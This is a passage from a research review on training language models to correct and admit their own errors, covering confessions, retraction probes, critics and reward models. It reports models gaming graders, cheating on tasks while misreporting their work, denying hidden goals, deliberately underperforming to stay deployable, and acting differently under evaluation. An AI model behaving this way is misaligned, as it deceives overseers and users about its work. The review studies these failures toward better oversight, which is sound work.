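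In the second phase, the model answers new questions and a frozen copy of it acts as the reviser. The reviser receives the full answer, marked right or wrong, and computes a probability for every token in it. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the reviser's. This turns a single mark of "wrong" into detailed feedback, because the reviser's probabilities differ most from the model's at a small number of tokens. In one example, those tokens were in the faulty part of an argument about symmetry.

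Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 49.8% to 57.6% after the first phase and to 60.3% after the second. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's average rose from 41.1% to 50.3% and then to 51.5%. Fine-tuning on only the models' correct answers gave 54.3% and 46.7%, respectively, so including the failed attempts seems to have helped.

It is less clear how much of this is self-correction. To test revision directly, He and colleagues gave Qwen its first attempt and told it whether that attempt was right. Revising raised the original model's accuracy by 1.1 points and the fully trained model's by 5.3. But telling the model that its answer is wrong removes the hardest part of the task. During the second phase, accuracy rose even as phrases such as "let me start over" became rarer and answers became about half as long. The model seems to have learned to avoid mistakes more than to correct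 them as it goes.

*REVES* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness of reinforcement learning. When a model gives two wrong answers and then a right one, standard training over several attempts rewards the whole sequence, including the wrong answers. *REVES* instead turns each attempt into two new exercises, one in which the model has to revise the answer and one in which it has to judge whether the answer is correct. The model then trains on these exercises along with the original problems, 7,298 in mathematics and 1,015 in coding.

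On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the model could try each problem up to 32 times and saw the results of public tests after each attempt. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with REVES solved 29.5% of the problems, compared with 25.5% after standard training over several attempts and 23.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The three versions' first-attempt scores were within 1.4 points of one another, so REVES mainly improved revision.

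The mathematics results show how much this depends on an outside signal. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when stopping is based on either an answer key or the model's confidence.

| Test and training | One attempt | Up to four, answer key decides | Up to four, confidence decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, ordinary reinforcement learning | 10.4 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| AIME 2025, REVES | 9.3 | 22.3 | 15.1 |
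| MATH, ordinary reinforcement learning | 76.1 | 79.4 | 78.6 |
| MATH, REVES | 76.8 | 85.6 | 76.2 |

With the answer key, REVES was far ahead on both AIME and MATH. When the model relied on its own confidence instead, most of the lead on AIME disappeared, and its MATH score was slightly lower after revision than on the first attempt. As in Huang and colleagues' experiment, the answer key kept the model from changing correct answers.

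Liu and colleagues also found that the model improved much less when they generated the exercises only once, at the start of training, than when they generated new ones in every round. The model learns little from practising how to fix mistakes it no longer makes. This is another disadvantage of human revision histories, which don't change as the model improves.

### Leaving correct work alone

SCoRe's results in mathematics suggest that a model can gain more from keeping its correct answers than from repairing its wrong ones. Training only on repairs does little to teach a model to keep correct answers, because every example requires a change.

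A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills in several at a time, wherever it is most confident, rather than writing from left to right. It usually can't change a token once it has filled it in. In *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?*, Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained a small diffusion model, with 125 million parameters, to do so. They took partly completed solutions, replaced a few correct tokens with wrong ones to which the model itself gave high probability, and trained it on three tasks: filling the blanks, repairing the wrong tokens and reproducing the correct ones.

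The model solved 44.05% of a set of school maths problems when it filled in eight tokens at a time. A version trained without the third task solved 7.51% and made more changes, 2.31 per answer compared with 1.27. The model writes its solutions as short programs, so one bad change can ruin an answer.

The size of this gap depends on the setting. When the models filled in one token at a time, they scored 54.97% and 46.55%. The better model made almost no changes in that setting, so learning to reproduce correct tokens must also have improved its first choices.

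Delaying edits also helped. In a separate comparison, the model scored 19.0% with editing switched off, 26.5% when it could edit at any time and 30.6% when it had to wait until 90% of the answer was filled in. By then the model has more context for judging each token.

Models that repair code have a similar fault. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that should round halves away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The faulty version rounds halves the wrong way, and swapping "floor" and "ceil" on two lines fixes it. A model rewarded in training only for correct repairs rewrote the whole function and introduced new errors.

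To get enough faulty programs, Ke and colleagues had the model put bugs into correct ones, which gave them 10,242 examples in Python. They then changed the reward so that, among correct repairs, smaller ones earn more:

reward = 1 − β × σ((cost − average cost) / standard deviation)

The cost is the number of changed lines divided by the length of the faulty program. The average and standard deviation cover the correct repairs in a group of attempts. The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. An incorrect repair receives no reward. The penalty applies only if enough attempts in the group are correct, so that the model learns to fix the bug before it learns to change fewer lines.

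For example, three correct repairs of a 20-line program might change 2, 2 and 14 lines, or 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 of the program. With β = 0.05, the two small repairs each receive a reward of about 0.98 and the large one about 0.96. This small difference is enough to favour the small repairs because reinforcement learning compares attempts within a group. Even the largest correct repair receives a far higher reward than a failed one.

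The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing chips. A repair counts as precise if it passes the tests and changes no more than the reference repair does.

| Training | Python: correct | Python: precise | Verilog: correct | Verilog: precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Reward for correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
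| Reward for correctness and small edits | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Rewarding only correctness produced more correct repairs but far fewer precise ones. The edit-aware reward improved both.

When a model reviews its own work, often nothing needs to change. To test how models handle this case, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, asked them to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct. Qwen3.5-4B left 30.6% of the programs unchanged. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only passing the tests, it left 19.3% unchanged. Models with 9 and 27 billion parameters also became more likely to change correct code.

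Zhan and colleagues argue that the same reward makes edits larger, but their evidence is mixed. The average edit grew from 3.9 to 8.3 lines during training. On the test programs, though, the 4B model's edits shrank slightly, from 15.3 lines before training to 13.8 after.

Zhan and colleagues address this by checking which edits were needed. A program takes each changed block, puts it into the reference repair in place of the corresponding change, and runs the tests. Suppose a model fixes the loop in utils.py by changing one line but also rewrites four others. Only one of its five edited lines was necessary, so its precision is 20%. With the scoring weights they chose, this repair would earn about 0.78 points, while changing only the faulty line would earn 1.

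With this reward, the 4B model passed the tests about as often as with the test-only reward (55.3% versus 55.1%), but it changed only 3.0 lines on average and left 48.0% of the correct programs alone. None of its training examples contained a correct program. In Zhan and colleagues' comparison, Ke and colleagues' reward gave a slightly lower pass rate of 53.3% and left 43.3% of the correct programs alone.

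These are still poor results for a model that is supposed to review its own work. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model, left only 48.0% of the correct programs unchanged and broke 9.3% of them. Asking the models to fix the program wrongly implied that it had a bug, so they might do better if asked only to check it.

### Errors without an automatic check

All of these methods need a way to check correctness during training. Ye and colleagues' program tracked which quantities were ready. SCoRe, Self-Distillation Zero and REVES used answer keys or tests, and the methods for precise code repair also ran tests. He and colleagues leave subjects without such a check as an open problem.

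Human revision histories include many errors that no program can detect. A Wikipedia editor may notice that a source doesn't support the sentence that cites it. A maintainer may reject a change that would make the project harder to extend, even though it passes every test. A student may drop an argument after an expert points out that it is weak. People made these errors in real work, whereas a script plants errors where it can check the repair.

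The two kinds of training data could therefore complement each other. Developers might use human corrections to train a model that judges essays or designs, then use its judgements in place of the answer key when another model trains on its own mistakes. None of the studies in this section tried this. The judge would have to be very reliable, since Ye and colleagues' classifier was 99% accurate overall and still helped very little. Human records would be noisy training data for the judge because they contain many bad edits and changes that correct nothing.

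## Whether models admit earlier mistakes

A reliable judge might help a model repair essays and designs, but it wouldn't by itself make the model admit that the earlier version was wrong. Suppose a user asks when a lease ends, and the model answers March 2027. Two messages later it drafts a letter to the landlord with the correct date, March 2028, and doesn't mention the change. The user may already have put the wrong date in a calendar. A model can also admit an error without correcting it. If the user objects to the first answer, the model may apologise and then repeat March 2027.

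Experiments also show that a model can become more likely to admit a mistake without becoming more likely to fix it. When Chen and colleagues relabelled a false sum, Llama-3.3-70B was far more likely to reject it, but no more likely to give the right answer.

### What edit summaries and commit messages teach

Many Wikipedia editors don't describe their changes. *Edisum* counts more than 500,000 edits to English Wikipedia articles in August 2023 that had no summary. The site receives over three million edits a month, so very roughly one edit in six lacks a summary.

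When editors do write a summary, its accuracy depends on their experience. Two researchers separately coded the 100 edits in the sample, so each result is a range from the share of summaries that both marked to the share that at least one marked. They found 40–64% of anonymous editors' summaries misleading, compared with 12–32% of experienced editors'. Experienced editors were no more likely to give a reason for the edit (20–40%, compared with 20–44% for anonymous editors). Each group had only 25 edits.

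The coders also judged that a language model could work out the reason from the diff alone in only 8–28% of cases. A model trained to write reasons from diffs would often have to guess, which is a bad habit for a model meant to be candid about its own work.

None of the coders' categories covered whether an editor admitted a mistake. Summaries of reverts often explain what was wrong, but usually with somebody else's edit. *Edisum* leaves these summaries out of its training data because the reasons for a revert are hard to infer from the text. PEER was trained on edit summaries, but when it deleted the scandal it had invented, its output didn't mention that the scandal was invented.

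The evidence on commit messages is more indirect. Programmers usually write them as commands, and "Fix the loop that skips the first price" reads the same whether the programmer wrote that loop yesterday or a stranger wrote it years ago. OctoPack's filter against "I've" and "I'm" probably made admissions of mistakes even rarer.

Training on revision histories that rarely acknowledge mistakes would probably teach a model to fix its errors without mentioning them, at least when it writes commits. Next-token prediction pushes a model towards the frequencies in its training data. If programmers fix 1,000 of their own bugs and say in 20 of the commit messages that the bug was theirs, a model that learned this pattern perfectly would admit its mistakes 2% of the time. The habit may not spread to conversations, because models learn how to talk to users mainly in later training. No published experiment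 seems to have measured whether training on revision histories changes how often a model retracts a statement.

Correcting a mistake without mentioning it also does less harm in a repository than in a conversation, because anyone who reads the diff can see the old line. A user who has acted on a wrong answer needs to be told that it was wrong.

Developers could try to recover the missing admissions. A program could look for commits in which programmers repaired their own lines, and a language model could rewrite each commit message to admit the mistake. Some of these synthetic admissions would be false because tracing a bug to its source is unreliable.

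### Retraction and belief

A model can't honestly retract an error that it doesn't recognise. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, therefore looked for errors that models could recognise but might not mention. Their test works as follows:

1. The model answers a question such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". Suppose it says Hillary Clinton.
2. In a separate conversation, the researchers ask the model where Clinton was born. If it says Chicago, it has the knowledge to see that its first answer was wrong, and they keep the example.
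3. They return to the first conversation, with the answer in place, and let the model continue writing. Nobody asks it to check anything.

In a second set of questions, models must name the child of a celebrity's lesser-known parent, which is hard for them even when they can name the celebrity's parents. Both sets also include correct answers, to test whether a model retracts those too. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each model retracted and, in brackets, the share of its retractions that were justified.

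| Model | Birthplace questions | Celebrity questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 25.8% (90.1%) | 14.8% (77.2%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 11.2% (88.2%) | 2.9% (96.7%) |
| Olmo 2, 7B | 13.2% (98.8%) | 1.5% (88.2%) |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 53.0% (91.3%) | not reported |

The small models retracted at most about a quarter of the wrong answers, though their retractions were usually correct. The larger Llama did much better but still failed to retract nearly half of its recognisable errors.

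Even these figures may be generous. Another language model decided what counted as a retraction, and its instructions accept any statement that reveals a conflict with the question. One of the examples in those instructions names the football manager Guus Hiddink as somebody born in Sydney and adds that he was born in Melbourne, "near Sydney". This counts as a retraction although it contains no admission of error. (Hiddink was in fact born in the Netherlands.)

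A model that doesn't retract a wrong answer might register the error and not mention it, or it might treat the answer as right while writing, even though it judges the answer wrong when asked separately. To find out which, Yang and Jia trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's hidden state whether an answer is true. They trained it on 2,400 general knowledge questions with right and wrong answers, none of which involved retraction, and called its output the model's belief.

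The probe was poor at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones, but much better at predicting which answers they would retract. This favours the second explanation, that the models mostly failed to retract wrong answers because they represented them as true at that moment. Three measures of Llama's uncertainty predicted retraction barely better than chance, scoring between 0.505 and 0.533 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

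Yang and Jia then changed the belief directly. They computed the average difference between the hidden states after right and wrong answers to the general knowledge questions:

v = average state after right answers − average state after wrong answers

They replaced the hidden state h with h − αv in several layers at the last token of a new answer, where α sets the strength of the change. This makes the model represent the answer as more false. The models then retracted more than 70% of answers, compared with almost none under the opposite change, h + αv.

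This is good evidence that the signal influences retraction, but the 70% includes correct answers, so it is not a success rate. In one version of the experiment, the researchers added the word "is" after each answer so that Llama couldn't stop there. Pushing Llama towards disbelief raised the share of wrong birthplace answers it retracted from 57.4% to 97.2%, but only 50.3% of its retractions were justified. If half of the answers were right, as Yang and Jia intended, Llama also retracted about 96% of the right ones.

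The same version shows that models fail to retract wrong answers partly because they stop too soon. Without steering, Llama ended its reply immediately after 74% of its birthplace answers. Adding "is" more than doubled the share of wrong answers it retracted, from 25.8% to 57.4%, perhaps because Llama then wrote where the person was born, which contradicted its answer. Adding "is" made no difference on the celebrity questions.

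Belief also affects what the model writes after that. A model's attention mechanism determines how much each earlier token counts and what information it passes on. Yang and Jia copied each separately from a steered Llama into an unsteered one. Copying how much the answer counted barely changed retraction on the birthplace questions (59.4%), but copying the information it passed on produced nearly the full effect (97.8%). Steering therefore seems to work mainly by changing how the model represents its answer.

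Fine-tuning gave more useful results. Yang and Jia fine-tuned Llama on training questions of the same two kinds, adding "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer" after each answer. Llama then retracted 84.5% of its wrong birthplace answers and 90.3% of its wrong celebrity answers. But on the birthplace questions, the share of its retractions that were justified fell from 90.1% to 78.2%. Again assuming that half its answers were right, it withdrew about 24% of the correct ones, up from about 3%.

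After the training, the original probe was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model had apparently become better at judging its answers, and this judgement carried over into what it wrote. However, it had also learned to state whether it was right after every answer, which is closer to a compulsory check than to a spontaneous admission. The test questions were also of the same kind as the training questions, so it is unknown whether the skill extends to other kinds of error. In a small experiment on school maths, pushing Llama towards disbelief at the point of a mistake led it to the right final answer in 20% of cases.

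If models retract answers because they believe them to be wrong, training on revision histories could help by making models better at judging what they have just written. That requires accurate labels, but many later versions in these histories are no better than the earlier ones.

Yang and Jia left out reasoning models because these often retract what they've said, with phrases such as "Wait, no", and discuss alternatives at length. Their figures therefore don't describe today's strongest models. But a model that corrects itself in its private reasoning hasn't admitted the mistake to the user, who may see only the final answer. If the model made the mistake in an earlier message, the user still needs to know that the earlier answer was wrong.

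### Training a model to admit errors when asked

A model that rarely volunteers its mistakes might still admit them when someone asks. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 to do this with 770 short conversations. In each, a user asks a school-level question, the model answers, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. Each of the 385 questions appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The training covers both the answer and the honest reply, so the model learns to make mistakes as well as to admit them.

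The test was very different, with the model working as an agent or tutor that had a hidden goal and instructions to keep it secret. In one task, it had to book conference visitors' flights and secretly choose only American Airlines, although other airlines were far cheaper. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether it had a hidden goal. The original GPT-4.1 always denied it, for an F1 score of 0. The trained model scored 0.98, where 1 means it admitted every hidden goal and never confessed to one it didn't have. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

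It's surprising that so few admissions of factual errors had such a broad effect. But a model can confess in this test only by breaking its instructions, so a less obedient model would be more likely to confess. The training did make the model less obedient in general. It followed system instructions over a conflicting user request 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think that this contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause. The training made the model more honest about pursuing the hidden goals but didn't stop it from pursuing them.

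Li and colleagues ran two further experiments that matter for revision histories. In the first, they masked the wrong answers, so that the model read them but learned only to admit them. Detection of hidden goals dropped sharply on two of the four tasks, and the model revealed no details on any of the four. In the second, they added an instruction to answer falsely, which made the wrong answers more like what the model would write itself, and some of the benefit returned.

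Loss masking removed most of the benefit of learning to admit errors here, which complicates the case for using it. Masking may have this effect because learning to give false answers makes the model less honest, which leaves more dishonesty for the admissions to correct. When the researchers trained the model on the first replies alone, its accuracy in saying whether its answers were true fell from 99% to 72%.

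The second experiment used expert-level questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong every time, usually with the same wrong answer. When the admissions in the training data followed the truth, the model was trained to call its usual answer false. It was in effect learning to say things it didn't believe, and the wider honesty mostly disappeared. Most of that honesty came back when the admissions followed the model's belief instead and called the usual answer true.

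Human revision histories seem poorly suited to this training because people made the errors, and the model may not believe that they are errors. Suppose a model firmly believes that a disputed battle took place in 1643. Training it on a record in which an editor apologises for writing 1643 teaches it to retract a claim it still believes. Yang and Jia's fine-tuning avoided this problem by including only wrong answers that the model could recognise as wrong.

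It may be enough for the errors to come from a similar model. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra parameters to produce an honest review, and switched them on only after the model had answered. They tested the method on a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to exploit invented quirks in how it was scored, such as a preference for answers that mention countries' populations, and to deny doing so. On its own, this model never admitted exploiting the quirks, but with the extra parameters it flagged 96.6% of the affected answers and passed 95.3% of the clean ones. An ordinary Llama reviewing the same answers flagged only 46.1%, so the reviewer probably used knowledge inside the model.

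Overall accuracy was 96.0% whether the training examples came from the altered model or from the original Llama. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' result, but the original Llama is far more similar to the altered model than any human editor is. Dietz and colleagues also tried to keep only examples in which the model was aware of its misconduct. They trained each version once.

### Confessions

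In ordinary reinforcement learning, admitting a fault can lower a model's reward. The scheme in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) avoids this by scoring the answer and the admission separately. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a report, in which it lists what the answer was supposed to do, assesses whether the answer did each thing, and notes any doubts or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward depends only on the report's honesty and never changes the reward for the answer, so a model that admits to cheating keeps any reward it gained by cheating.

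In one example, a user wants a letter from a chef, with sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model doesn't count reliably, so it puts "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to persuade the grader that the lengths are right. In its confession, it reports it didn't meet the requirement.

The grader of a confession can make mistakes too, so a model could try to deceive it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an honest confession can still be more likely to be rewarded than a lie. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution. Cheating is then more likely to be rewarded than an honest attempt. A lie in the confession might also succeed 50% of the time, but the model can easily show how it cheated, and the grader can easily check this. Confessing honestly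 is the better strategy if it convinces the grader more than half the time.

An experiment with a weak grader that was bad at counting words supports this argument. As training went on, the model's answers fooled the grader more often, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all of its failures. The argument is strongest for deliberate cheating, because the model then has evidence to report that it lacks after an honest mistake.

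OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%. OpenAI defines this as a share of all cases, not just those in which the model misbehaved. The model would therefore have hidden about 9% of its failures if it had misbehaved in half of the cases, and 44% if it had misbehaved in a tenth of them.

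Almost all of the missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Unrecognised mistakes are also the main limit of the method for the errors in revision histories, since people mostly correct mistakes they made in good faith. The training doesn't require knowing whether the answer was right, so it is easy to use widely, but for the same reason it can't correct a sincere false belief. For example, a model that thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia can honestly report that it answered the question correctly.

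A confession could still catch some of the errors in Yang and Jia's test, though OpenAI didn't check this. It makes the model go through the requirements one by one, including "born in New York City". Going through that requirement is similar to answering the separate question about Clinton's birthplace, which the model could do.

The 2026 follow-up compares confessions before and after a newer training run. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, its confessions after training more often stated that it had failed a specific requirement and less often that it was unsure.

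Results got worse on one test, in which the model learns that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50%. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it gave them to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues regard most of these cases as borderline, but the cases show that a model can admit what it did without saying why, much as an edit summary can describe a change without giving the reason for it.

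Confessions also cover only the questions in the report. Barak and colleagues note that a model might answer all of them honestly and never mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. They don't yet know whether a model reports more accurately on its own answers than on another model's.

### Learning from stories about candid AI systems

Another possibility is to show the model early in training how a candid AI system behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI influences a model's later behavior. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. For two of the models, they added invented documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems face difficult situations and behave either well or badly.

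Each test question describes a situation and offers a good and a bad action. In one, an AI designs its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before any fine-tuning:

| Text about AI in the training data | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
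| As found, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| As found, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The second column of results matters most because the researchers wrote no documents for those situations, so the models had learned something more general than the right answers. The difference also remained after fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit.

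This result indirectly supports training on records of candid correction. If stories about AI systems that accept oversight make a model more likely to choose to accept it, then stories about AI systems that notice and report their mistakes might make it more likely to do the same. But Tice and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, and picking the honest option is much easier than noticing an error during a long task. They also used thousands of documents for each situation, and those documents were about AI, whereas a commit is about code and was usually written by a person. The result therefore supports training on invented accounts of an AI admitting its errors more than training on raw human histories.

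Kimi-Dev's training data already included lines in which an agent realises that it has opened the wrong file, but its developers didn't measure whether the model became more candid about its mistakes. Researchers could find out by running Yang and Jia's test on models trained with and without such lines.

### Misreported work in the models of 2026

Developers now publish some evidence on how honestly their models describe their own work. The clearest is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September. In an automated audit, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. However, it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When instructed to assert something it knew to be false, it complied more often if it judged the harm to be low. On factual questions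 without access to sources, it declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers.

Accounts of Anthropic's June card for the previous generation also suggest that a model can become much better at summarising its work and still be careless about checking its claims. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a test in which 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries of its code were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes the card's review of 886 sessions of everyday use inside the company, where Mythos 5 repeatedly skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

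Misreports can also be hard to detect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post based on a few days of testing, reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. At first, even those 10% looked like grader errors because the model described its solutions so convincingly. A closer look showed that the numbers in its description differed slightly from those in its code, and that the difference changed what the solution did.

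The same post gives a reason for caution about test results. In a task designed to tempt the model, adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but hardly changed Fable 5.1's. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimates that Mythos 5.1 treated an audit as a test and let that influence a choice in 35% of transcripts, and that Mythos 5.2 did so in 43%. The card for Mythos 5.2 gives little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, so the audits may make the models look more honest than they are in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise warns, in a note added six days after publication, that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

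## What this means for supervising work people cannot fully check

Overseers who can't rely on a model's account of its own work need other ways to check that work. Revision histories might help them train an automatic judge or a critic that points out faults. The histories might also give people a trail of changes to inspect.

### Treating the later version as the better one

A reward model scores outputs, and reinforcement learning can use those scores in place of a test or a human rating. Developers usually train a reward model by paying people to say which of two outputs is better. An edit pair seems to contain that judgement already, since whoever replaced the old version presumably preferred the new one.

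Suppose a reward model gives the old version a score of r₁ and the new one a score of r₂. The usual training loss is

loss = −log σ(r₂ − r₁), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns the difference in scores into a probability that the new version is better. If the old version scores 1 and the new one scores 3, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference, so the model learns which version is better but not whether either is right.

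Reading both versions doesn't seem to be enough to teach a model this preference. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) checked which versions from pairs of buggy and fixed code appeared in a training corpus. It found only the fix for 14% of pairs and only the bug for 7%, yet the code models still tended to reproduce bugs more than fixes.

In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained reward models on more than 350,000 pairs of programs. Some pairs came from commits that changed a single file, and others came from programming contests or from correct answers with bugs added. A commit was included only if several language models agreed that the change had one clear purpose, such as fixing a bug or making the code more readable. A language model then wrote a request that the code might have answered.

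On a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs, the largest Themis model, with 32 billion parameters, picked the better program 91.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for the best existing reward model in the comparison. But the scores for correctness and readability measure different things. Most of the correctness pairs come from contests and exercises in which tests or people had established which program was faulty, and Themis scored 94.3% on them. About nine in ten of the readability pairs are commits, so the "right" answer is again the version that a programmer ended up with. Themis's score of 87.6% on those pairs mainly measures how well it predicts programmers' choices.

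The main experiments also don't separate the commits from the other training data, so we don't know how much the commits helped. The commits probably cover something that contest code doesn't, because most existing reward models did much worse on correctness pairs from commits than on those from contests.

Prose has no tests, which makes a judge trained on edits more valuable and harder to evaluate. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used 1,282 paragraphs that language models had written and professional writers had edited. They trained a small model to prefer the edited version and to predict the quality scores, from 1 to 10, that came with each paragraph. The table shows how often it agreed with human judges on five sets of texts, next to the results of Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text:

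| Texts compared | Reward model | AI detector |
|---|---|---|
| AI text and human text | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Long stories, by AI or people | 80.6% | 72.6% |
| AI drafts and professionals' edits of them | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| Award-winning authors and students imitating them | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| AI responses, judged by the public | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Average | 74.3% | 65.0% |

The detector averages 65%, even though it wasn't designed to judge quality, because the judges usually preferred human writing. The reward model could have learned the same shortcut, since an AI wrote every earlier version in its training data and a person had worked on every later one. But it also learned something else, because it scored 20 points higher than the detector on the authors and students, where no AI was involved. On the public's judgements of AI responses, it did no better than chance.

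Chakrabarty and colleagues then used the reward model to choose the best of 20 edits of each draft, and asked nine professional writers to rank the results. They report that the writers agreed with the model's preferences 66% of the time. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two texts only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, but about 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points.

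These judges are useful for work that professionals can already assess, but supervision needs a judge for work that they can't. A judge trained on people's edits may have the same limits as the editors. In a talk called *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike, who led research on this problem at OpenAI, describes an experiment in which small models labelled the training data for larger ones. The larger models clearly outperformed the small ones on ordinary language tasks, but barely did so at judging responses, which is what a reward model does. Leike takes this as some evidence that training on human ratings will stop working as models overtake people, though he notes that people differ from small models.

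A judge also has to withstand attempts to fool it, since reinforcement learning favours whatever scores highly. When Paul and colleagues tested Themis on pairs of correct and incorrect programs altered to mislead a judge, its accuracy was 81–83%. That was the best result in their comparison, but Themis still misjudged nearly one pair in five. Mislabelled training pairs, in which the later version was reverted or contained a new bug, would add to these errors.

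### Critics that point out faults

A critic is a model that describes specific faults, which an overseer can't learn from a low score. Checking a described fault is often easier than finding it.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticise summaries using something close to a revision history. People criticised summaries and rewrote them in response. In one example, a summary sets a story in a medieval kingdom. The critique points out that the setting is a video game, and the new summary adds that the kingdom is in Minecraft. This edit pair comes with the reason for the edit, which many commits lack. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues masked the summaries when they fine-tuned their models to criticise.

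They then asked people to find faults in summaries of long passages, with or without eight critiques from the model. When the writer of a summary had planted a fault, people found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without. The share of valid criticisms was about the same in both conditions (71% and 73%), so people weren't simply accepting whatever the model suggested.

A model is less useful as a critic if it can detect a bad answer but can't explain what is wrong with it. To measure this gap, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question, then chose between them in two ways. One used the model's own estimate of whether each answer had a flaw. The other used its written critiques, which people or a program judged for validity. If the first method picks better answers, the model detects flaws that its critiques leave out.

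The estimates worked better than the critiques for summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but worse for addition and reading comprehension. With summaries, the gap was no smaller in larger models. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might partly recognise poor summaries by the style of the person who wrote them, which wouldn't help it name a fault. These models are from 2022, and the result may be different today.

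OpenAI's CriticGPT applied the idea to code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it as follows:

1. ChatGPT answers a programming request.
2. A contractor edits the code to add a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if reporting it in a code review.
3. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
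4. Critics write several critiques of the altered code, and the contractor rates them, partly on whether they mention the bug.
5. A reward model learns to predict the ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to score well.

When reversed, the contractor's edit is a small revision history that fixes a bug, and the contractor's description of the bug serves as an unusually informative commit message. The description also makes critiques easier to rate, because the contractor knows at least one thing that a good critique should mention. Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse.

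Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques of code with planted bugs to those written by human contractors more than 80% of the time. The contractors had a median of five years of Python experience and typically spent 50 minutes on each critique. For errors that ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs than the contractors did. Contractors who worked with its critiques reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did alone, and still found more problems than contractors who worked without them.

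McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that one person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, they showed the critique to another person, who agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Still, it shows that a critic can find errors a human reviewer has missed, even when it has trained only on code and most of the tasks don't involve code.

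The test most relevant to supervision was less encouraging. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard competition problem, one correct and one faulty, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Critiques did not improve their choices by a statistically significant amount. Leike calls the result "a resounding 'maybe'" and expects a stronger critic to do better. McAleese and colleagues suspect the test put the critiques at a disadvantage, because the solutions took many attempts to produce and each critique took only one.

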